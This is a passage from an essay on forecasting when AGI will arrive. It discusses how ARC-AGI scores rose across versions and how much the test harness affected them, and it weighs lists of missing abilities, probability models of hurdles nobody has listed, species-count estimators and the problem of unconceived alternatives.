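The best recent record of what happens to a listed hurdle comes from ARC-AGI, a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not by how many it already has, so he wanted problems that nobody could prepare for. In an ARC-AGI-1 task, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The rules use only basic ideas, such as objects and simple geometry, and people need about 30 seconds per task.

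At first, Chollet seemed to have found a real hurdle. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the series, reports that as language models grew, they kept improving on other benchmarks but not on this one. Scores rose sharply only in late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to reason at length before answering. Models without this step still did poorly in March 2026. So more data and larger networks had not been enough without a new method.

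The table shows how the target changed with later versions. The July 2026 scores come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The early scores for the first two versions are from competition winners, who had much less computing power than AI companies do, so the rise looks somewhat steeper than it was.

| Version | What the designers meant to isolate | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
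| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Working out a new rule from a few examples | About 20% (2020) | 97.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, with several steps and interacting rules | 24% (2025) | 90.4% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Exploring, modelling, choosing goals and planning without instructions | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |

High scores on the first two versions of ARC-AGI may partly reflect training on similar puzzles. A company can have a model generate millions of them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, whether on purpose or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the same matching of numbers to colours as ARC-AGI, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours. If such training did raise the scores, part of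 the success resembles Deep Blue's, because the models have less general ability than their scores suggest.

The third version is an example of items being added to a list late. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report from January, named exploration, planning, memory, goal acquisition and alignment as new capabilities that systems would need for it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes each version as a response to limitations that progress on the previous one had revealed. AI researchers had studied exploration and planning for decades, but anyone who had used a high score on the 2019 puzzles as a threshold for AGI would have left them out.

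ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, how the game works and what counts as winning. A system that completes a level gets credit equal to the square of its efficiency relative to a human baseline, so one that needs twice as many actions gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels the first is worth a fifteenth of the total. A system could therefore score 0.5% by matching people on the first level of one game in 13 and failing everything else.

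Humans are said to solve 100% of the games because the foundation kept a game only if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it completed every level. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score about 48% on the public games by the same scoring rule.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 were flat at first and then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch, 0.5%, and that two newer models did no better. By late July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. The first few results showed no trend that a forecaster could have extended, which supports Erdil's advice not to extrapolate on tasks that AI can barely do.

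### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 99.9% for Astra on the same set of games. The difference comes from the *harness*, the software that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long.

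In July, OpenAI found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from only its past moves and brief notes. When the history grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. With both problems fixed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much text. An observer could easily have concluded from the original failures that Sol was bad at exploring or planning, when much of the trouble came from the harness deleting its reasoning and past moves.

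TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. The article also corrects a comparison, widely repeated in the press and by TNW itself, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, which is still eight times as high.

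ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it tests every company's model under the same conditions, and because ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage under those conditions. But the adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since a human player doesn't forget her reasoning after every move. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepts general-purpose settings open to all users, but not software that contains knowledge of the test. He has good reason for this distinction, since a harness that researchers built around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

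Astra scored 99.9%, but ARC Prize does not call it AGI. ARC Prize had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI had arrived, which is sensible because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and real problems often have neither. But it also admits it was wrong to expect that AI would go on needing many more actions than people to learn a new game. In the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

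ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. The foundation has always described the gap between AI and AGI as a moving target, and passing a test often reveals what the test left out, though critics may see the new tests as moving the goalposts. Forecasters can use a score to judge how close systems are to passing the current version, but not how many more versions there will be. The next versions may also be different in kind. ARC-AGI tasks have always been easy for people and hard for AI, whereas few people ever produce a major innovation. The designers may be running out of tasks that are hard only for AI.

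### Ten abilities from psychology

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) took their list from human psychology. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To turn this into a score, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. The theory is based on more than a century of *factor analysis*, a statistical method that looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well and treats each group as a sign of an underlying ability.

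One definition of AGI uses adapted human tests to score ten broad abilities, each worth up to ten points. A system that scores all 100 points counts as AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
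| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

If all ten abilities are necessary, AGI can arrive only when the slowest one does, and the total score can rise for years without bringing AGI closer. The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two models. At that rate, the missing 43 points would take another 42 months, which gives AGI in early 2029. But long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience, scored zero both times, so extrapolating its own trend would mean it never arrives. Hendrycks and colleagues also chose equal weights because they wanted to reward breadth, and they had no evidence that ten points of memory take as much work as ten points of mathematics.

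Factor analysis finds abilities by looking at how people differ, so it can't detect one that all healthy adults have to the same degree. Moravec's paradox suggests that machines may struggle with these abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues partly correct for this by adding questions that almost any adult could answer, such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, but they had to think of those questions themselves.

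Psychologists don't agree on a single list either. *AI Evaluation* (2014), an earlier survey that also considered the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory as a basis for testing machines, notes that psychologists have identified many abilities and arranged them in different ways.

### What could show that a list is complete

If Hendrycks and colleagues had left out long-term memory storage, GPT-5 would have scored 57 out of 90, or 63%, and the other nine results would not have shown that anything was missing.

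They could reply that their list is complete by definition, since it tests for AGI as they define it. That settles what the word means, but not whether a system that scores 100 points could do virtually any cognitive task. They acknowledge that they leave out physical skills and specialised professional know-how, and that the score doesn't directly predict automation.

Agreement between independent lists would be some evidence that they are complete. But the list Hendrycks and colleagues published only months before ARC-AGI-3 came out clearly differs from what ARC-AGI-3 tests. Exploring an unfamiliar environment and choosing a goal are central to ARC-AGI-3, but neither is a separate item among the list's ten abilities. The list also includes hearing and lasting memory, which ARC-AGI-3's games don't test.

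Chollet has suggested that AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent a task that is easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This criterion doesn't require a list of missing capabilities in advance. But it can't help a forecaster much, because it gives no estimate of how many such tasks remain, and a failure to find more might only mean that people have stopped looking in the right places.

Erdil avoids the problem by listing resources instead of abilities. The human brain produces human intelligence, so a machine should be able to match it with the brain's processing speed, the computation it does in a lifetime, the data a person sees, and a learning algorithm at least as good as the brain's. He thinks engineers already have everything except the algorithm. It is easier to argue that this list is complete than that a list of abilities is, although a sceptic could add that children also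 have bodies, and teachers who respond to what they do.

But all of the uncertainty is now in one item, the undiscovered algorithm. To estimate the chance of finding it by 2030, Erdil assumes that the search will take between 10^30 and 10^45 FLOP of computation in total. The lower figure is roughly the most that people could have used so far, and the higher one is an upper limit on what evolution could have used. He treats each of the 15 factors of ten in this range as equally likely, and expects the total computation used to grow by three factors of ten by 2030. This gives a 3/15, or 20%, chance, which he halves to 10% in case his model is wrong. He thinks the true figure is probably significantly higher, because engineers could make up for a worse algorithm with more computation. The estimate depends almost entirely on the range, since nobody knows what the algorithm is.

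### Today's candidates

It helps to ask whether each hurdle people now propose is an ability or a mechanism. A machine needs every ability in the definition of AGI, but it may not need any particular mechanism, just as language models didn't need hand-written rules.

One missing ability is learning on the job, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is the best-known proponent of the view that its absence is a hurdle. He argues that people are useful at work less because of their raw intelligence than because they pick up context, notice their own mistakes and improve over months. A language model normally starts each session with the same network as before, however much its user corrected it the previous day. The scores of zero for long-term memory storage support his argument. Developers can train a model for a specific job, but while a human restaurant owner learns as she works, someone who wanted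 to train an AI to run a restaurant might first have to collect thousands of files from owners or build a simulated restaurant.

The usual reply is that a model can keep notes and read them later, so its network doesn't need to change. The ARC-AGI-3 results give this some support, because models got much better at learning a game once they could keep their earlier reasoning. But a game takes a person at most about 20 minutes. Patel is concerned with what a worker learns over half a year, much of which she might find hard to write down. A stronger test would give an AI system the same job for six months, without changing its network, and see whether it is much better at the end than at the start.

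Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the missing capability is a *world model*, an internal model that predicts what will happen and what the system's own actions will change. In his view, learning to predict text teaches a system how people describe the world, which is a poor substitute for learning how the world behaves. He expects machines to need methods that learn from video and other sensory data.

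Astra is evidence against the strongest version of this argument. ARC Prize found that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and used those rules to plan. In one maze game, where Astra could also run its own code, it wrote programs for navigation, combat and the movements of guards, and checked their predictions against what happened. This is a world model in the ordinary sense. LeCun's supporters can reply that the rules of a grid game are easy to write down, unlike the way a wet towel folds. The physical world is therefore still a plausible hurdle, but language models evidently can work out how some new environments behave.

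The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks are unreliable on problems unlike those in their training, and that they need explicit symbols and rules, as in algebra or a computer program. In the spring of 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation agreed in part, writing that reasoning models do well where they know enough about a subject and can check their answers exactly, whereas human reasoning isn't tied to a subject in this way.

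Both sides can claim Astra's success. It invented a shorthand algebra for the games, with symbols for positions, objects and planned moves, which fits Marcus's view that such problems call for symbols. But ARC Prize says Astra generated the notation itself while playing, so engineers apparently didn't have to add a separate symbolic part. Astra has made a lot of progress if the hurdle is the ability to use symbols on a new problem, but if the hurdle is a built-in symbolic mechanism, developers may be bypassing it. Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which doesn't include symbolic structure among its ten abilities because its tests measure what a system can do, not how it does it.

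Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes the most radical proposal. He expects that language models will never become AGI, even with further training and better tools, and that somebody will eventually discover a learning algorithm more like the brain's. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a roughly uniform learning system. Its design fits in a small genome and has changed little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet people have used it to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which it evolved for. In 2025 he pointed out that groups of people can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without outside help, and that AI systems were nowhere near doing this. He thinks the right algorithm might need only one gaming graphics card, even for training.

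Some critics reply that the brain is messier than any language model, which makes it strange evidence for a simple algorithm. Others note that several different network designs now perform about as well as the *transformer*, the standard design for language models, but not much better, which suggests that scale matters more than the algorithm. But all of these designs could share a limitation that the brain lacks, which weakens this argument. Another reply is that AI systems might find the new algorithm themselves. Byrnes could then be right that a new algorithm is needed, and forecasters who extend present trends could still be roughly right about the date.

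Byrnes's proposal is also the hardest to test. Progress on ARC-AGI-3 counts against some claims about world models and symbols, but Byrnes can accept all of that progress and still expect language models to stall before they can run a company. He can't describe the missing algorithm because he would have to discover it first. A forecaster can therefore list it but has almost no basis for estimating how much work it involves, and would need other kinds of evidence to estimate how long a new paradigm takes to find.

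## How an unlisted requirement changes the date

Forecasters can list Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm as a requirement and argue about it. They can't do this for a requirement nobody has thought of, but they can work out how far one would move the date. That depends mainly on whether researchers have to meet the requirements one after another and whether there is another way to build AGI.

### Three hurdles and a fourth

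The numbers in this model are invented. Suppose AGI requires three more discoveries, each taking four years on average. The waiting times follow an *exponential distribution*, which means the chance of making a given discovery in the next year is always the same (here about 22%), however long people have been trying.

Clearing all three hurdles takes 12 years on average if researchers can start on each only after clearing the one before, and 7.3 years if they work on all three at once. In the second case, they clear one hurdle after 4/3 years on average, a second after another 4/2, and the last after another 4.

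If there is a fourth hurdle that no forecaster listed, the total rises to 16 years when the hurdles are tackled in sequence, but only to 8.3 years when they are tackled in parallel. With four searches running at once, the first success comes after one year on average, and the remaining three hurdles then take as long as the original three did.

The parallel figure assumes that somebody works on the fourth hurdle from the start, even though no forecaster has listed it. Often nobody can, because the hurdle is discovered only after the others are overcome, as wet concrete was for driverless cars. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss a similar problem with AI agents that book travel. Developers have to let these agents fail in real conditions to learn what goes wrong, which takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects. Unlisted hurdles are therefore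 more likely than listed ones to come last and to delay the date by the full time they take to overcome.

| Average years to AGI | Three hurdles | Fourth hurdle, with work on it from the start | Fourth hurdle, found only after the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed hurdles in sequence | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Listed hurdles in parallel | 7.3 | 8.3 | 11.3 |

The date also depends on how long the unlisted hurdle takes. If it takes 20 years on average instead of four, the parallel total is 21.5 years even if work on it starts immediately, so one very hard hurdle can determine the date almost by itself.

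Forecasters more often give the chance of AGI by a certain date. In this model, researchers who work on any one hurdle from the start have an 80% chance of clearing it within 6.4 years. Their chance of clearing all three in that time is 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) if they work on them in parallel, and 22% if they work on them one after another.

A forecaster doesn't know how many hurdles she has missed, so suppose the number follows a *Poisson distribution* with an average of one. This gives a 37% chance that she has missed none, a 37% chance that she has missed one, and a 26% chance that she has missed more. To allow for them in the parallel case, she multiplies her estimate by

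e^(−u(1 − p)),

where u is the average number of unlisted hurdles and p is the chance of clearing each one by the date. If they are as hard as the listed ones, the 51% falls to 42%. If p is only 30%, perhaps because nobody is working on them yet, it falls to 25%. In sequence, even unlisted hurdles of ordinary difficulty cut the 22% to 11%.

All of this assumes the hurdles are independent. If a single breakthrough would clear every hurdle, the chance of success would be 80%, and an unlisted hurdle would not change it.

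### Other routes and unnecessary items

The model so far allows only one way to build AGI. Suppose there are two independent routes, each with a 30% chance of success by the date. Both fail with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so the chance of AGI by then is 51%. A forecaster who knew of only one route would estimate 30%.

Even an unlikely second route to general AI can make up for unlisted hurdles on the first. If those hurdles lower the first route's chance of success from 51% to 42%, an independent route with a 16% chance brings the overall chance back to about 51%. But real routes may share a hurdle. For example, a brain-like algorithm and a larger language model might both depend on somebody finding a way to learn from much less experience. If two routes share a hurdle that has a 50% chance of being cleared, and each has a separate 60% chance of clearing the rest, each route has a 30%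 chance of success. Together they give only a 42% chance, compared with 51% if they were fully independent.

A list can also include a hurdle that turns out to be unnecessary. Removing one of the three hurdles raises the chance from 51% to 64%. In 2020, for example, Cotra thought that developers might need long and expensive training to teach a system to learn unfamiliar things efficiently. By 2023 she thought language models could do without much of this ability, because they already have so much knowledge and can keep notes. In *AI Timelines*, a written debate between Habryka, Cotra and colleagues, she called this the biggest adjustment to her timeline. If a list includes one unnecessary hurdle and omits a real one of the same difficulty, the two mistakes cancel out.

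Researchers may also meet an unlisted requirement unintentionally by training larger models. In *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, the researcher Matthew Barnett points out that AI progressed quickly in games, language and mathematics once people applied the right approach, which often involved scale. If scaling meets half of all unlisted requirements without taking extra time, the average number that matter falls from one to a half, and the chance of AGI is 46% instead of 42%.

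### When unknowns lengthen, shorten or widen a forecast

If a forecast is already very short, unknown hurdles mostly lengthen it. In the 2023 debate, Cotra observed that when the question is whether AI will take four years or more than four, nearly every doubt is a reason to expect more, since there is little room for it to come sooner. Another participant asked why the same wasn't true of 20 years. Cotra answered that it might be, but many more big and difficult things happen in 20 years than in four.

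A forecast that is long only because of one hard requirement or one slow route has much more room to move earlier, so unknowns can shorten it. Automating AI research is one way this could happen. Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, argues that AI companies might need to automate only this one capability, because the resulting systems could soon clear any remaining hurdles. If automated research were five times as fast, a hurdle that takes human researchers four years would take about ten months. But an unlisted hurdle that AI must clear before it can do research would still add four years. Some later hurdles may also require experiments that nobody can speed up by five times.

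If a forecaster is as likely to have listed too many hurdles as too few, her distribution should get wider without moving much. Suppose she knows that exactly three hurdles remain, in sequence, each taking four years on average. She gives an 8% chance of AGI within four years and a 6% chance that it takes more than 24. If the number of hurdles is instead equally likely to be one, two, three, four or five, the average wait is still 12 years, but the chance of AGI within four years rises to 20% and the chance that it takes more than 24 rises to 10%. A forecaster who responds to her ignorance only by choosing a later median fails to account for this wider spread.

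*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, a 2023 essay by the AI safety writer TsviBT, proposes a model of this kind. He would start with a mixture of *Erlang distributions*, each of which describes the total time for a given number of sequential steps whose durations are exponentially distributed. He would use a mixture because he doesn't know how many insights are missing. He would then adjust it for the number of people doing original AI research. He did not fit the model to anything, and he presents his estimates as rough. He gives a 3% to 10% chance of AGI within 10 to 15 years and a median of about 2075.

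Whether unknowns help or hinder also depends on the field. davidconrad, a commenter on the 2023 debate, had found that they were mostly obstacles in civil engineering and consumer products. For solar panels and Moore's law, he thought that surprises had been evenly balanced or even mostly helpful. One explanation is that a bridge needs every part to work, whereas a chip can improve for any of several reasons. A benchmark score is like the chip in this respect. To the extent that AGI needs every ability on a list, it is more like the bridge, so a forecaster who moves from predicting when a score will reach some value to predicting when AGI will arrive should expect more of the surprises to be bad.

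Erdil's forecast in the same debate shows how much a general suspicion of missing something can change the date. His median for AI that can do 99% of fully remote jobs was 40 years, while Cotra's was 13. He would roughly have agreed with Cotra if he had completely trusted a computation-based model like Davidson's, but he gave a 50% chance that, in 30 years, he would think such a model had captured most of what mattered. He thought it plausible that everyone was missing something important, though any particular candidate he could name was probably not it.

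A simple average shows how partly trusting a model can change the date so much. Suppose the model has a median of 13 years and gives an 80% chance of arrival within 40 years, but the chance is only 20% if the model has left out something important. Weighting the two cases equally gives a 50% chance, so the median is 40 years. The model's own median has almost no influence on this result.

Erdil's later forecast, in the Forethought essay, had a median of 2045 for a similar target, about 18 years earlier than the one he gave in the debate. He had expected AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, and it took less than two. Forecasters with excellent records had given only a 2.3% chance of a gold medal by 2025, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It. Allowing for unknowns did not protect Erdil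 from a large error, because many of the surprises since 2023 have been advances that came sooner than expected.

### Where each method can miss a requirement

When a forecaster reasons by analogy, the missing requirement is a difference between the two cases that she has not noticed. She chooses a case to compare with AGI because the two are alike in the ways she has thought to check. Moravec compared brains and computers by speed and left out the learning a brain has already done. Measuring the retina more carefully would not have revealed this omission.

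When a forecast extrapolates a trend, the missing requirement is something the trend's measure does not record. For example, no task in METR's suite requires working with people, so METR's time horizon can double every four months whether or not systems are getting better at it, and the chart would not show a lack of progress.

TsviBT gives a reason to expect benchmarks to omit the same abilities that companies neglect. Developers train AI systems on tasks that are short, easy to score and rich in examples. These qualities also make tasks convenient for benchmarks. Abilities that take a long time to show, are hard to score and have few recorded examples are likely to be missing from both the training and the test.

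One of his candidates appears in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, which calls an idea "originary" if the person who has it came up with it instead of copying it, even if others had it first. For example, a child forms most of the concept of a chair independently before attaching the word to it. On this view, language models mostly skip forming concepts for themselves, and that is the ability that matters for AGI. Existing tests could not easily distinguish originary ideas from copied ones, since both lead to the same correct answer. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer because its games are unfamiliar, and Astra's invented notation looks like evidence that models can form at least some originary ideas.

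An extrapolation from growing resources can also leave out a resource that AGI needs. TsviBT quotes Carl Shulman's argument that AI is unusually likely to arrive soon because developers are moving through the possible amounts of computation much faster than they used to. TsviBT replies that the argument works only if developers are scaling up everything AGI needs. In his view, one necessary input is original thought about the nature of intelligence, which has grown far less than computation. Hiring more people may not help much if each insight depends on the one before, as in the sequential version of the model.

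He also doubts the common intuition that AGI must be close because nobody can see what still stands in the way. Someone has to design a bridge to hold weight, even if nobody knows of anything that would stop it. Kokotajlo offered animal breeding as a counterexample, since breeders get results without understanding genetics. TsviBT answers that breeders select among animals that evolution has already made work extremely well, and AI developers have no comparable stock of working minds. This answer is weaker than it was in 2023, because developers now build each system on top of capable earlier models. But it is still a good reason not to assume that developers know how to build AGI just because they know of no obstacle.

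A requirement that researchers seem to have met can still include one that nobody listed. People sometimes say that AI needs only memory, or only *self-play* (learning by playing against copies of itself), and consider the requirement met when somebody publishes a version that works. As TsviBT points out, most versions of an idea are much less powerful than the best one. AlphaZero used self-play to master chess and go, but nobody thinks it acquired everything that a child gets from play.

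### Whether base rates and trends already include surprises

The best reply is that forecasters don't need to list every hurdle, because past cases and trends already reflect hurdles that nobody foresaw.

For base rates, the reply draws on research into the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take by imagining that each step will go to plan. Kahneman and Lovallo's 1993 paper describes a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team expected to take 18 to 30 months. Then one member, a curriculum expert, remembered that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The project took eight years. The record of other teams was an accurate guide even though nobody could have said what would go wrong. Bent Flyvbjerg later turned the idea into a procedure for planning large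 construction projects. Planners look up how far similar projects overran and add a matching allowance to their own estimates.

This is a strong argument for estimating AGI from how long other technologies took, but it assumes that AGI research will meet unforeseen obstacles about as often as those projects did, and of similar size. Kahneman's team was doing the same kind of work as the teams in its reference class. Forecasters have no such class for AGI, and a list of only successful projects leaves out the obstacles that stopped others for good. The argument also doesn't apply to every analogy. An estimate based on the amount of computation in a brain includes no allowance for delays, because that figure doesn't measure how long engineers take to get things working.

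Cotra and Erdil told Kokotajlo in a debate that his forecast left too little room for *Hofstadter's law*, the joke that everything takes longer than expected, even after allowing for Hofstadter's law. He replied that the law was essentially the planning fallacy, so it applied to forecasts that imagine a series of steps but not to forecasts that extend a trend. People don't halve the slope of a Moore's law graph to allow for surprises, because the graph already includes the delays of earlier years.

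He did apply the law to his early scenarios, which he had built by imagining each step. He could easily picture AGI in 2025, then two years away, so he doubled the wait and arrived at a median of 2027. He saw no reason to lengthen the longer scenarios, which depended more on trends. His median has since moved to 2030, but that date is for a more demanding target.

Habryka and colleagues also disagree about how to make the correction. Kokotajlo would add about three years to a forecast, and he understood Cotra and Erdil to favour multiplying it. For a four-year forecast, adding three years and doubling give answers only one year apart, but for a 30-year forecast the answers are 27 years apart.

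A fair way to apply his distinction is to split the forecast. Suppose a trend takes 51 months to reach its threshold and the forecaster adds 12 for gaps the measure doesn't cover, as Lifland and Jurkovic do in more detail. Doubling only the 12 months, which come from imagined steps, raises the total from 63 months to 75, while doubling everything raises it to 126. The smaller correction seems more reasonable if the trend holds and the threshold is right.

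But the trend may not hold. A past trend accounts for future obstacles only if they turn up at about the same rate as before and are no harder relative to the resources available. Fisher and Severini make this assumption explicit by describing three possible worlds, in which innovations outrun bottlenecks, keep pace with them or fall behind. The old rate is a good guide only if innovations keep pace. They cite economic research which found that research productivity halves about every 13 years across the economy, so effort has to double in that time to keep progress steady. The AI field has grown faster than that, with papers increasing by about 11% a year in Davidson's data, but nobody can count on such growth indefinitely.

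The record also contains few large obstacles. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Epoch AI co-founder Tamay Besiroglu counted the major abilities that AI had gained over about ten years, while training computation grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude. He listed difficult games, then sophisticated language, and then perhaps abstract reasoning with programming and mathematics. That is roughly one gain for every three orders of magnitude.

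If future gains come one after another at the same rate of three per decade, each takes about three years and four months. In *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett thinks that perhaps one or two major hurdles remain, which would mean a wait of three to seven years. Erdil suspects more hidden complexities, and eight of them would take 27 years. The rate is uncertain, because three gains in a decade are statistically compatible with an underlying rate of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 per decade. Besiroglu also decided in hindsight what to count as a single gain. So even if a trend has continued through every obstacle so far, we may learn little from it about how often such obstacles occur.

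### Counting hurdles that nobody has named

Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch some of the animals in a forest and want to know how many species they have missed. The most widely used method, *Chao1*, looks at the species that turned up only rarely. If f1 is the number of species caught exactly once and f2 the number caught exactly twice, the estimated number of unseen species is

f1² / (2 f2).

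*Statistical Methods for Estimating Complexity from Competition Experiments between Two Populations* (2013) describes someone who captures 50 birds from 15 species, four of which appear only once. So many single captures suggest that the catcher missed other species. If two other species appeared twice, the estimate would be 16/4, or four unseen species.

The formula comes from comparing how likely a species is to turn up zero, one or two times. Suppose there are S species, and each turns up λ times on average. The expected numbers seen zero, one and two times are Se^(−λ), Sλe^(−λ) and Sλ²e^(−λ)/2. Putting the last two into the formula gives Se^(−λ), the expected number unseen. If some species are rarer than others, the expected number unseen is higher than the formula gives, so Chao1 is a lower bound. *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* (Rajaraman, Chandra and colleagues, 2020)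 gives the proof. The bound can be well below the truth. For microbes in the soil of an apple orchard, Chao1 gave 1,241 species, while the three other methods in *Species richness estimation with high diversity but spurious singletons* (2016) gave between 1,477 and 1,552.

A forecaster could apply this to expert opinion by asking several experts to list the hurdles between present AI and AGI, and treating each mention as a capture. If six hurdles appear on only one list each and another three appear on exactly two, the estimate is 6²/(2 × 3) = 6, so at least six hurdles are missing from every list.

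She can also estimate the chance that the next hurdle an expert mentions will be new. The statistician I. J. Good showed that this chance equals the *missing mass*, which *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) also defines as the combined probability of everything not yet seen. To estimate it with Good's method, she divides the number of hurdles mentioned only once by the total number of mentions. If 6 hurdles were mentioned only once and the lists contain 20 entries, counting repeats, the estimate is 6/20, or 30%.

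These are useful prompts for a forecaster who thinks her list is complete, but the estimate of six depends heavily on how she divides the hurdles. Biologists mostly agree on which birds belong to the same species, whereas nobody has settled whether "long-term memory" and "learning on the job" are one hurdle or two. If she decides that two of the single mentions are the same hurdle, f1 falls to four, f2 rises to four, and the estimate drops from six to two. If she instead splits one of the double mentions into two hurdles, f1 rises to eight, f2 falls to two, and the estimate jumps to 16.

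An expert may also name something that AGI doesn't need. If no other expert names it, it adds to f1, the number of requirements mentioned only once. Because the formula squares f1, a few of these mistakes can inflate the estimate a lot. Microbiologists have the same problem when errors in reading DNA look like species that turned up once.

Shared blind spots are a more serious problem, and they shift the estimate in the opposite direction. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that no finite sample can reveal a large group of species that each have almost no chance of appearing, so they assume a minimum probability for every species. A forecaster can't justify the same assumption about hurdles. If all the experts trained in the same field and read the same papers, there may be hurdles that none of them would ever name, however many experts she asked.

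The estimate gets worse when experts copy from one another. Suppose each expert who named a hurdle alone had first discussed it with one colleague, who then added it to their own list. The six hurdles that were mentioned once would now be mentioned twice, so f1 and the estimate would both fall to zero. The lists would look complete, although nobody had learned anything new about AGI. TsviBT worries that AI forecasters defer to one another a lot, which would have this effect. Asking neuroscientists, teachers and people who manage large projects would help more than asking another ten AI researchers.

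Even a reliable count would not give a date. The number of experts who mention a hurdle reflects how easily it comes to mind, not how long it will take to clear. A hurdle that nobody mentions could affect the date more than all the others, as the 20-year hurdle in the model showed.

### Unconceived alternatives

Philosophers of science have long studied shared blind spots. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*, defines an *eliminative inference* as one that supports a conclusion by excluding all its competitors. A detective who clears every suspect but one makes such an inference, and it fails if the culprit was never on the list. The physicist Pierre Duhem doubted that physicists could ever be sure they had thought of every possible hypothesis.

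The philosopher Kyle Stanford made this a historical argument in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. As Votsis summarises it in a review, scientists throughout history have failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of their day supported about as well as the theories they accepted. Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably in the same position. He grants that elimination works well in everyday life, where people are good at thinking of all the serious possibilities, but he doubts that it works for fundamental theories, where the record is much worse.

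Forecasters reason by elimination to both early and late dates for AGI. Someone who thinks AGI is near because researchers have cleared every obstacle she can think of may have overlooked one, and someone who thinks it is far off because she sees no route except scaling may have overlooked another route. Erdil's forecast was long partly because he saw no other clear path if scaling failed.

How far Stanford's argument applies to AGI depends on what is missing. If developers mostly need to fix familiar kinds of failure, their situation is closer to everyday life, and experience should make their lists fairly good. If they need a new theory of learning, as Byrnes thinks, their situation is closer to the cases Stanford worries about. Engineers have an advantage over theorists, because a system that lacks something essential will eventually fail at a task, and they can then look for the cause.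 This doesn't help a forecaster, who has to give a date before the failure happens.

The historical record can show that something is likely to be missing, but it doesn't provide a typical number of missing items or a typical delay. Stanford's argument is therefore a good reason to give some probability to unlisted hurdles and routes, but it doesn't show whether that probability should be 10% or Erdil's 50%.

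## Forecasts that make explicit room for unknown obstacles

Stanford's argument doesn't yield a figure for what a forecaster may have missed, but some forecasters have supplied one anyway. The clearest example is the *benchmarks-and-gaps* method, which Lifland and Jurkovic published in April 2025 as one of the two methods behind *AI 2027*. The other method extends the trend in METR's time horizon. Both predict when a company will have a superhuman coder, a system that can do all the coding in AI research much faster and more cheaply than the best engineers. Benchmarks-and-gaps lists what such a system still needs, and the last item covers anything missing from the rest of the list.

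### From a benchmark to a superhuman coder

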